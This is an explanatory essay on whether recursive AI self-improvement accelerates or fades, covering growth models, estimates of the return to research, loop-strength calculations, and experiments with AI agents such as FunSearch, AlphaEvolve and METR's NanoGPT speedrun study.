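The main reply to Kelly is that a more intelligent scientist needs fewer experiments. Suppose one of 1,000 water samples contains a poison, and a laboratory has ten machines that each take a day to run a test. Testing the samples separately takes up to 100 days. A cleverer technician numbers the samples in binary, which needs ten digits, and prepares one mixture for each digit, containing a little of every sample whose number has a 1 in that position. If the test still detects the diluted poison, the ten results give the poisoned sample's number after one day, but no further intelligence can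 produce the answer before the machines finish.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, apply similar reasoning to the search for drugs. They try to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster and automated screening made testing a collection of compounds ten times cheaper. Their explanation centres on *predictive validity*, the correlation between a compound's score on a laboratory test and its later performance in people. A test with a validity of 1 ranks compounds perfectly, and one with a validity of 0 ranks them at random.

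In one of their cases, a tenth of the candidates are good enough to become drugs, and each test has a pass mark that a tenth of all candidates would reach. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are good, and a single test with a validity of 0.9 finds about 71 of them, or one for every 14 candidates. Two tests in a row with a validity of 0.7 find about 30, or one in 33. Three tests with a validity of 0.6 find only about 14, or one in 70. The single test also passes a smaller proportion of duds. The sequences do worse because each extra test wrongly rejects some good candidates.

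Testing more compounds is a poor substitute for using a better test. With the same bell-shaped distributions, the best score among 1,000 random candidates is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best among 10,000 is 3.85. The winner's real quality is, on average, its score multiplied by the test's validity. With a validity of 0.5, testing ten times as many compounds raises the winner's expected quality from 1.62 to 1.93 standard deviations above the mean. Raising the validity to 0.6 and still testing only 1,000 gives 1.94. To match the result of testing 1,000 compounds with a validity of 0.9, a laboratory would have to test about 200 million with a validity of 0.5.

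Scannell and Bosley's figures come from simulated compounds, and their account of the rising costs is a hypothesis. They suggest that good tests lead to cures, after which researchers move on to diseases that have only poor tests. They also explain that validity is hard to improve because measuring it precisely would require giving many compounds to people and comparing the outcomes with the test scores. By the time researchers have enough results to do this, they need the test less. An AI might guess better than a human scientist which tests to trust, but it would still need clinical data to check its guesses. The reply therefore weakens Kelly's objection but does not refute it.

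### Fixed limits and delays

No reasoner can change physical laws or choose between theories that fit all the existing data equally well. The limit on forecasting a chaotic system is almost as firm, although nobody knows exactly how far ahead the weather can be forecast. The time an experiment takes usually only delays the answer, and the number of experiments needed depends heavily on who chooses them.

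Amodei's forecast for biology combines these kinds of limit. He guesses that powerful AI could make major discoveries at least ten times as often, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. His evidence is that a few people make many of these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters, and that many could have come years earlier. He cites the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which took 25 years to develop after scientists first came across the bacterial system behind it. This example is weaker than it looks, because much of the delay was a lack of knowledge that people had to get from experiments. Researchers reported the DNA sequences in 1987, but nobody showed by experiment that they belonged to an immune system until 2007, and the gene-editing method followed in 2012. Better scientists might still have run those experiments sooner.

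Amodei entertains the idea that biology could advance a thousand years in five to ten, but he doubts that it could advance a hundred years in one. The reason is that each round of building, testing and learning takes time. If a round takes four months, 30 rounds fit in sequence into ten years, but only three fit into one year. Running more projects in parallel produces more discoveries but doesn't make room for more rounds in sequence.

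In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter doubted that anyone could be confident there is no way to speed up or get round most of the bottlenecks Amodei lists. That is a good reason not to treat his list as permanent. But a bottleneck will still slow progress unless a workaround exists and somebody finds it quickly, and finding it may itself take experiments.

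Better science could remove some of the delay in clinical trials that looks like bureaucracy. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and the statistics support him. By the usual standards, showing that a drug raises the recovery rate from 50 to 55 per cent takes about 1,560 patients in each group. If it raises the rate to 80 per cent, about 40 are enough. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. But the trials had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus in everyday life, and better vaccine design could not have shortened that wait.

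## When self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

A system that improves itself gets better at finding improvements, but it also uses up the easy ones. Self-improvement accelerates if the first effect outweighs the second, and fades if it doesn't. Writers after Good stated this condition in words, and economists have recently tried to quantify it.

### Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), based his argument on a *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent again, and the 25th machine is nearly eleven times as intelligent as the people who started. Chalmers considered the objection that returns might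 diminish, but thought small differences in ability often produce large differences in what people design, and gave the example of Alan Turing and an average person.

Chalmers gave no scale for measuring whether one mind is 10 per cent more intelligent than another. He also did not say how long a generation lasts, so twenty-five generations could take a week or 250 years.

Yudkowsky had already borrowed a number from nuclear physics, *k*, the average number of further reactions that each reaction sets off. A chain reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one. In *Permitted Possibilities, & Locality* (2008) he described a crude but fast AI that reaches k > 1 and cascades past human level. His analysis ruled out such an AI climbing steeply from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stopping. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) uses the example of an investor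 to explain why having a feedback loop proves little. If she reinvests half of any money she finds, her income soon rises, but if she reinvests only 0.1 per cent of her earnings, the loop will take a very long time to make any difference.

Yudkowsky's 2013 report on returns on cognitive reinvestment looked for evidence about the strength of the self-improvement loop, partly in human evolution. Brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and he saw no sign that each further gain had required exponentially more selection pressure. He concluded that returns on improving a brain had not fallen steeply. But larger brains did not make natural selection any better at improving brains, so the example is evidence about returns on investment without reinvestment. The report proposed a research programme but did not measure a returns curve for AI.

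Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, reduced the question to a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power here means the amount of skilled design effort, not the quantity Yudkowsky measures in bits. *Recalcitrance* is how strongly the system resists improvement. If the system supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, growth is only linear. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence goes to infinity in finite time.

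The formula's weakness is that nobody can observe recalcitrance directly. One can only calculate it by dividing effort by progress, so the formula fits any history. It makes predictions only when combined with a rule for how recalcitrance changes.

### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones supplied such a rule in 1995, in a model of technological progress that Cunningham and colleagues and others now apply to AI. Let A be *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. For instance, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 by 2026, so A rose 700-fold on that measure. Let R be research effort. Leaving out a constant, the model is

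dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β).

The exponent λ describes how progress responds when more researchers work at the same time. If they duplicate each other's work, doubling their number less than doubles progress, and λ is below one. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, R^λ ÷ A^β. Each doubling of effort multiplies this rate by 2^λ, and each doubling of efficiency divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore stays steady if efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of effort. The ratio λ/β is the *return to research*, r.

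With a fixed human staff and β = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the last. If AI instead does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises with A if λ > β, or equivalently r > 1, and falls if r < 1.

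The table shows three cases with β = 1, in which the first doubling takes one year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient.

| | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research, r | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Each doubling compared with the last | 15% longer | the same | 13% shorter |
| First ten doublings | 20.2 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| Next ten doublings | 81 years | 10 years | 1.4 years |
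| Infinitely many doublings | never | never | 7.7 years |

The last figure comes from adding 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² and so on, which approaches 7.7 however many terms one adds.

An r above one therefore doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. In the accelerating column, the first thousandfold gain takes almost six years. The rate of acceleration depends on λ − β, so r alone doesn't determine it. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5, but each doubling takes only 13 per cent less time than the one before.

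The model also assumes that AI does all of the research. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a result by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that growth accelerates if machines take over all of invention, but stays steady if people must still do a sufficiently important part.

### Why a real loop takes time

Nobody expects infinitely many doublings in a real laboratory. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), traces the infinity to an assumption that improvements feed back instantly. But each trip round a feedback loop takes time. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel that distance. Similarly, when an AI system helps design its successor, the successor cannot contribute to the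 next round until somebody has built it.

Ord proves that capability can go to infinity in finite time only if the time each self-improvement step takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough. An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets this condition. In it, researchers run on the computers they design, so each doubling of speed halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series takes four years. But if every step takes at least a month, only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite.

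This rules out an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, but not in the looser one. A quantity that starts at 2 and squares every month passes four billion after five months. Ord points out that the model treats better AI as *more* AI of the same quality. He calls the result a labour explosion and regards it as a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

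Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, examines how delay affects a self-improvement loop that is barely strong enough to sustain itself. He defines a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, as the gain in research productivity that feeds back through the loop divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow if this number is above one and die away if it is below one. In his basic model, hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing the number. Delay limits how fast gains grow, because a gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an initial gain grows by at most half every six months, whatever the budget.

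To an outside observer, rapid progress isn't evidence that the loop has passed the threshold, because a large budget can produce it too. A loop that has just passed the threshold may also look like ordinary progress for some time. Burtsev's scenarios illustrate the mathematics and do not estimate where AI research stands now.

### Estimates of the return to research

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb assembled the best-known evidence on whether ideas are getting harder to find. New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder* describes their main example, transistors on a chip. The number of transistors grew at a steady 35 per cent a year, but the research effort behind that growth, measured as spending divided by researchers' wages, rose nearly 20-fold from 1971. Corn yields also rose steadily, while research effort grew sixfold on a broad count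 and more than 20-fold on a narrow one.

These figures show that ideas got harder to find in both fields (β is above zero), but not that r is below one. Over the 43 years to 2014, transistor numbers grew by 35 per cent a year, or almost 19 doublings, while effort rose 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings, so r for chips was above four. Corn yields only about doubled over a similar period, which puts r for corn between 0.2 and 0.4. A fully automated loop would accelerate with the r for chips and fade with the r for corn.

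The evidence for software is thinner. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared methods of estimating the model and applied them to several kinds of program. Some of their estimates of r are above one and others are below it, and the estimate for the chess program Stockfish is just below. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on several areas of machine learning and computer science and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which puts r above one.

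Eth and Davidson used the number of human researchers to measure effort, which could bias their estimate of r upwards. If efficiency doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, r would appear to be 1.5. But if the computing power for experiments doubled four times over the same years, and counts for half of all research effort, then effort doubled three times and r is only 1. Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the debate lacks strong evidence about r and that experiments are needed to provide it. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have since fitted an economic model to AI research and concluded that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* That conclusion again concerns β, and doesn't settle whether r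 is above or below one.

The value of λ is just as uncertain. In Eth and Davidson's illustration, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so λ is 1. Alan Chan and colleagues (2026) assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which implies a λ of about 1.4. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam says he thinks both values are far too high, because experiments with large teams of AI agents show logarithmic returns at best.

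If returns to the number of researchers were logarithmic, the loop would fade for any β above zero. Going from a thousand AI researchers to two thousand would raise the logarithm by only 10 per cent, while with β = 1 the work would become twice as hard. However, the experiments Naam relies on mostly test whether more agents can solve a harder problem together. AI research also contains many separate problems that agents can divide among themselves, and he accepts that more agents often solve problems faster. His evidence is stronger against the idea that a million copies of a mediocre researcher would make a conceptual breakthrough than against the idea that they would find a million small improvements.

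### Linked sectors

Better AI could improve more than software. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) model several research sectors that help one another. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in the quality of software increases the yearly improvement in software by 0.8 per cent and in chips by 0.3 per cent, while a 1 per cent rise in the quality of chips increases the yearly improvement in chips by 0.8 per cent and in software by 0.3 per cent. Progress in each sector would fade on its own, since 0.8 is less than one. But if both improve by 1 per cent, the yearly improvement in each rises by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 per cent, so progress in both accelerates.

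When the effects are unequal, self-improvement accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the table of elasticities is above one. This number measures how strongly the whole network feeds back on itself. Burtsev reaches a similar condition for competing laboratories. Even if progress at each laboratory would fade alone, the industry as a whole can pass the threshold if the laboratories learn enough from each other.

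The feedback can also be economic. In an extended model from Cunningham and colleagues, better AI raises output or revenue, which pays for more computers and data, which make AI better still. This loop could in principle accelerate even if no AI system does research. An estimate that covers only software may therefore miss part of the feedback, though that part is slower because people have to build chip factories and power stations.

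### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that diminishing returns make an intelligence explosion unlikely. As he defines it, an explosion requires the general intelligence of AI systems to grow at an accelerating rate until there is a break in human history. Bloom and colleagues found that even steady progress needs ever more researchers. If each round of improvements is harder than the last, Thorstad reasons, something must offset the added difficulty every round just to keep the pace constant, let alone increase it.

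A post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, makes a related argument using chess, where each equal gain in rating takes a larger increase in computing power. If the speed of self-improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence at time T grows roughly as T × log T. Multiplying the time by 100, from 100 years to 10,000, would multiply intelligence by only 200. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* adds that friction and repetition increase as a company puts more agents on a problem, which means a low λ in the growth model. It also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, which means a high β.

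The main reply is that Thorstad's evidence comes from fields such as corn breeding, where the improved product does not do further research. When the product is itself a researcher, research effort grows along with efficiency, and self-improvement accelerates if r is above one, even though each idea is harder to find than the last. Transistors, the leading example of declining research productivity, had an r above four.

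Thorstad could answer that chips were an unusually good case and that r may fall as researchers use up the best ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways an acceleration could end after a spurt. The first is a low ceiling on improvement. If code already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, even the best programmer can at most double its speed. The second is that AI may help with only part of the work. If training a model consists of two equally expensive steps and AI makes only the first one cheaper, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that step becomes free.

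The argument from chess has a different flaw, since it depends on how one measures intelligence. Ord points out that the same progress in chess looks linear when measured in ratings and exponential when measured in odds. Neither measure shows how much extra *research* a given gain would produce, and the loop depends on that. Thorstad's objection succeeds against Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and against any argument that goes straight from "AI can improve AI" to an explosion. But without a value for r, it can't establish that the loop will fade, and the estimates of r for AI software are too poor to supply one.

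### From 15 per cent to 9 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the present strength of the loop. They follow a small improvement once round it and multiply three elasticities. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

(efficiency gained per unit of research effort) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1.

The group takes the first elasticity, r, to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to triple every year, and ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. The third elasticity comes from comparing models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). One per cent more training compute is associated with about 0.065 more ECI points, and the group assumes that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. In their units, this elasticity is 6.5.

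The threshold for the second elasticity is then 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. An increase of 0.065 points then raises productivity by 1 per cent, which is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same rate when r = 1. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive to meet the threshold.

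Rescaling the capability index doesn't affect the answer. If a unit were twice as large, each unit would add twice as much to the logarithm of research effort, but a given gain in efficiency would add half as many units. The calculation therefore avoids the problem of finding a natural scale for intelligence, which Chalmers and Bostrom left open.

The group estimates the actual gain per point starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding tool and there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In between, Anthropic staff surveyed about another model, Mythos Preview, reported a fourfold *uplift*, meaning they got four times as much done with AI as without it. Spread evenly over 16 points, this is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or about 9 per cent a point. The strength of the whole loop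 is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, where 0.087 is the natural logarithm of 1.09.

A strength of 0.56 means that AI progress would slow down if the outside inputs stopped growing, not that it is about to slow down. With λ and β both equal to 1, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 36 per cent longer than the last. As long as staff and computing power keep growing, the loop adds to their effect. One per cent of outside growth produces another 0.56 per cent through the loop, which produces another 0.32 per cent, and so on. The total is about 2.3 per cent, so a loop well below the threshold can still more than double the rate of progress.

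Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and most of its inputs could be wrong by enough to matter.

- They think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from people's own impressions.

- Estimates of algorithmic progress run from about threefold a year for the first stage of training to tenfold for the whole process. Tenfold would make r about 2.1 and the strength of the loop 1.2, which is above the threshold.

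- Research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would make r lower.

- Some algorithmic improvements work well only in very large training runs, so better algorithms may be worth less without more computing power.

The average also hides a probable rise in the gain per point. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points raised productivity by a factor of 1.2 and the last eight by a factor of 3.3, the total would still be fourfold, but the recent gain would be about 15 per cent a point, roughly the threshold. The group concludes that the loop has so far been too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but doesn't rule it out in the near future.

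### Naam's larger gap

Fifteen per cent is less than twice 9 per cent, but Naam estimated in a September 2026 essay that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. A different reading of the fourfold uplift is enough to explain a gap as large as Naam's.

An engineer who writes code four times as fast produces less than four times as much research, because research also needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the gain in research output tends to be smaller than the uplift on human tasks. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If people's work counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift in a standard growth model multiplies total effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The table shows how the result changes with the assumed gain in research output, with the other two elasticities held fixed.

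| Gain in research output over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop | How many times too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 2-fold | 4.4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 1.6-fold | 3.0% | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 1.4-fold | 2.1% | 0.14 | 7.3 |

Naam's own evidence points to the lower rows. At OpenAI, each researcher's use of tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes) rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Gains of that size would make the loop about four to seven times too weak.

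These figures have problems too. A count of experiments doesn't measure their quality, and a researcher who chooses better experiments may learn more from the same number. Experiments also need scarce computing power, which may have slowed the count's rise regardless of how capable the AI was. The technical workers METR surveyed were not all AI researchers.

Still, Naam's range is a more plausible estimate of the average gap since early 2025 than 1.8, because the fourfold figure is self-reported and covers only one part of research. The remaining doubt is mainly about r. If r were 2 instead of 1, every gap in the table would halve, and Naam's five to ten would become two and a half to five. Whether the gap is 1.8 or five to ten also matters for progress below the threshold. A loop with a strength of 0.56 more than doubles the effect of outside growth, while one with a strength of 0.1 to 0.2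 adds only 11 to 25 per cent.

Faster progress at one company wouldn't settle the disagreement. In late 2026 METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports the objection that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if it can continue without such growth in spending.

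## How well AI research rewards guided search over blind search

AI research is partly a search for ways to build or train a model that improve a score such as accuracy or training speed. Knowledge of the subject helps even a blind search, because it supplies better candidates.

### Random search as a baseline

Many design choices in machine learning are *hyperparameters*, settings that a person fixes before training starts, such as the size of the network. Researchers used to choose them with a grid, trying every combination of a few values for each setting. In 2012 James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed that random values usually work better, because only a few settings matter much for any one problem. With two settings and nine trials, a grid tests three values of each setting, while random search tests nine. If only one setting matters, six of the grid's nine trials repeat earlier values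 of it. They also compared random search over 32 settings with careful tuning that combined manual and grid search. Random search did equally well on four of seven datasets and better on one.

Random search is effective when good designs are common. Sixty random trials have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the best 5 per cent of candidates, however many candidates there are. But the same chance of finding one in the top millionth requires about three million trials. So if random search does well, the reason may be that good candidates are common.

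This probably explains why Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found in 2019 that random search rivalled the leading methods for automatically designing the layout of a neural network, on both a language task and an image task. People had already chosen the building blocks, and most ways of combining them worked fairly well.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Language models can propose candidates that are not on any existing list, because they write programs. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, was the first to make new discoveries on established open problems this way. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes its five-step loop.

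1. A person writes a program that scores solutions, and a simple starting program with one part left open for improvement.
2. The system picks two stored programs, favouring those with high scores, and shows them to the language model in order of score.
3. The model writes what might be the next version.
4. A computer runs the new program. It discards any that crash, take too long or give invalid answers, and stores the rest with their scores.
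5. The system returns to the second step, and repeats the loop about a million times.

The system keeps several separate populations of programs. Every four hours it discards the worse half and restarts each from a good program in one of the surviving populations, so that the whole search doesn't get stuck in one dead end.

One problem given to FunSearch was to find as many points as possible in an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three points lie on a line. The best previously known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. Only four of 140 runs succeeded.

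The language model made a modest contribution to FunSearch's results. Romera-Paredes and colleagues regard it as a source of varied, working programs with occasionally interesting ideas, and think it made little use of information about the problem. Older methods of evolving programs change them at random, using rules that people must design for each problem. A language model has already learned what sensible code looks like, so more of its changes are worth testing. Beyond that level of ability, the choice of model had little effect on the results, and larger models brought no benefit.

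AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, does benefit from better models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it can rewrite hundreds of lines of code, where FunSearch changed at most 20, and that it gives the model more information about the problem and earlier attempts. It needs thousands of proposals instead of millions. In tests on matrix multiplication and a geometry problem, results got worse when Novikov and colleagues used only a small model. Results also got worse when they switched off evolution, so that the model no longer built on earlier programs. AlphaEvolve differs from FunSearch in several ways, so the reduction in proposals can't all be credited to the better model.

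AlphaEvolve has also improved AI development itself. It made one important operation in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened total training time by about 1 per cent.

### Random sampling from a language model

A fair test of code evolution needs a baseline that uses the same language model without evolution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) provides two. In the first, the model writes many programs independently of one another, and the experimenter keeps the best. This is blind search, although the model's training still shapes what it proposes. In the second, the prompt also includes earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of quality.

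Researchers compared independent sampling and a second baseline with ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second baseline did so on six.

How people set up each problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods tested improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem themselves so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. On another problem, ShinkaEvolve found the best bound in three runs out of three with expert advice in its instructions, and in one out of three without it.

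These comparisons used a single ShinkaEvolve run per problem and a small budget, so they don't show that evolution is useless. AlphaEvolve, which probably had far more money and expert advice, found an arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions, while neither baseline exceeded 438. Repeated selection may matter most on problems like this, where a good solution must build on many earlier ones.

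### Language models against classical optimisers

An ordinary optimisation algorithm can also tune the code that trains AI models, and it costs less to run than a language model. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using *autoresearch*, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model. Each trial trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts text. Every method had 24 hours on one chip, and the experimenters ran each three times. The table shows some of the nine methods, including versions with a more capable model.

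| Method | What it can change | Average best score (lower is better) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | nothing | about 0.991 | – |
| Small language model choosing settings | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing code | the whole program | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE, a classical optimiser | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
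| Claude Opus 4.6 with a classical optimiser | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |

TPE compares the settings that scored well with those that scored badly, and proposes new ones that resemble the good ones. It improved the score about four times as much as random search did, partly because it learned which settings need too much memory. Random search wasted more than half its trials on such settings. The small language model barely changed the settings it started with, so it rarely crashed but also rarely found better ones.

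Opus 4.6 and TPE effectively tied, since the difference between them is much smaller than the variation between runs. A combination of a classical optimiser and a language model did best. The optimiser keeps a running estimate of where the good settings are, and on 30 per cent of trials the language model receives that estimate and can propose different settings. This result suggests that the optimiser is better at keeping track of results, while the language model has more knowledge of how such networks behave. However, three runs on one small model are limited evidence, and more capable language models have appeared since.

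A larger experiment gave the agents more ways to use that knowledge. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, let two agents run 10,469 experiments over 27 days on recognising collisions in dashcam videos. The agents could combine different types of network as well as adjust settings, and the discrete choices alone gave 108,000 combinations. After 50 trials, the agents' best score was 0.985 out of 1, compared with 0.965 for random search.

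The comparison favours the agents, because Li starts counting only after fixing four bugs. By then the agents had run thousands of experiments and could see the results, while random search started with nothing. Li also gives 0.9245 as the best score of the whole project, which is hard to reconcile with either figure. The study is better evidence about which choices affected the scores. Among the experiments after the fixes, network design accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in scores and the fine settings for only 6 per cent. The most important choice was among six ways of extracting features from the video, and random search will soon try all six.

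### The apple-picking model

Agents often improve programs that experts have already worked on, and then stall. Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to train a small model by 11 per cent. He called the gains real but not groundbreaking. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this pattern by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks apples more cheaply than a person but can reach only the low ones. The share of apples left on the tree is

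λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H).

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending yields apples. The first term counts the low apples, which both humans and agents can pick, and the second counts the high apples, which only humans can pick.

For example, suppose a tree has 100 apples, 60 of them low. If r_A is 0.5 and r_H is 0.1 per $1,000, the agent finds low apples five times as fast per dollar.

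| Spending | Apples the agent picks alone | Apples the human picks alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 24 | 10 |
| $5,000 | 55 | 39 |
| $9,000 | 59 | 59 |
| $20,000 | 60 | 86 |

The agent is ahead up to about $9,000 of spending, and the human is ahead after that. With a second $9,000, the agent would find less than one more apple and the human would find about 24 more. So even when one agent is worth as much as one person, two agents may be worth less than two people.

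The cheapest plan is to use the agent first and then the human. After about $3,600 the agent has picked 50 apples, leaving ten low ones and 40 high ones. Both pickers would now pick at a rate of five apples per $1,000 (0.5 × 10 for the agent, 0.1 × 50 for the human), so the buyer should switch to the human. Picking the first 50 with the human alone would have cost about $6,900, so using the agent saved about $3,300.

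In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents brings a burst of progress, after which progress returns to the human rate. Standard growth models predict a lasting acceleration because they treat AI work as additional human work or as a multiplier on human work. Self-improvement can still accelerate if the apples make the robot taller and there are enough of them just above its reach. For example, progress speeds up if reaching 10 centimetres higher yields enough apples to raise the next robot's reach by 12 centimetres, and fades if it yields only enough for 8.

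Cunningham and Shetty present the model as a simplification. It assumes that finding one apple doesn't help anyone find another, whereas a human breakthrough often creates new easy improvements for agents to find. It also ignores the way agents can help people work faster. Its parameters are hard to measure. They estimate in one place that, as of March 2026, agents could add the equivalent of about a week of professional work to a well-studied program, and in another place about a month.

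### METR's expenditure horizon

In the table, an agent and a human achieve the same improvement at a budget of $9,000, which METR (2026) calls the agent's *expenditure horizon*. METR measured it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

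METR first estimated how much progress humans make per dollar. Two leading contestants recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8 per cent, or roughly 14 hours for each per cent. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from its code. After correction, because the model's estimates were lower than the contestants' own figures, this gave about 16 hours for each per cent. At $150 an hour, METR put the cost at about $2,500 per 1 per cent. Surprisingly, this cost stayed about the same while training time halved.

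METR then ran six AI models as agents, starting from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 chips. The agents measured their own progress, but training times vary from run to run, so the best of hundreds of measurements usually looks better than it is. When METR repeated the measurements, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon and a final speed-up of about 1.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 was second, with a horizon of $2,300 and a speed-up of about 1 per cent.

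The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the ideas from these two models, but those accounted for only 50 to 60 per cent of the speed-up. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by checking how long each training step took. He would have rejected others, such as stopping the first time the model reached the target, because they were too closely fitted to this contest. He described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants. By contrast, people working on the same contest invented Muon, a training method that cut the time by 21 per cent and that developers have since used in much larger models.

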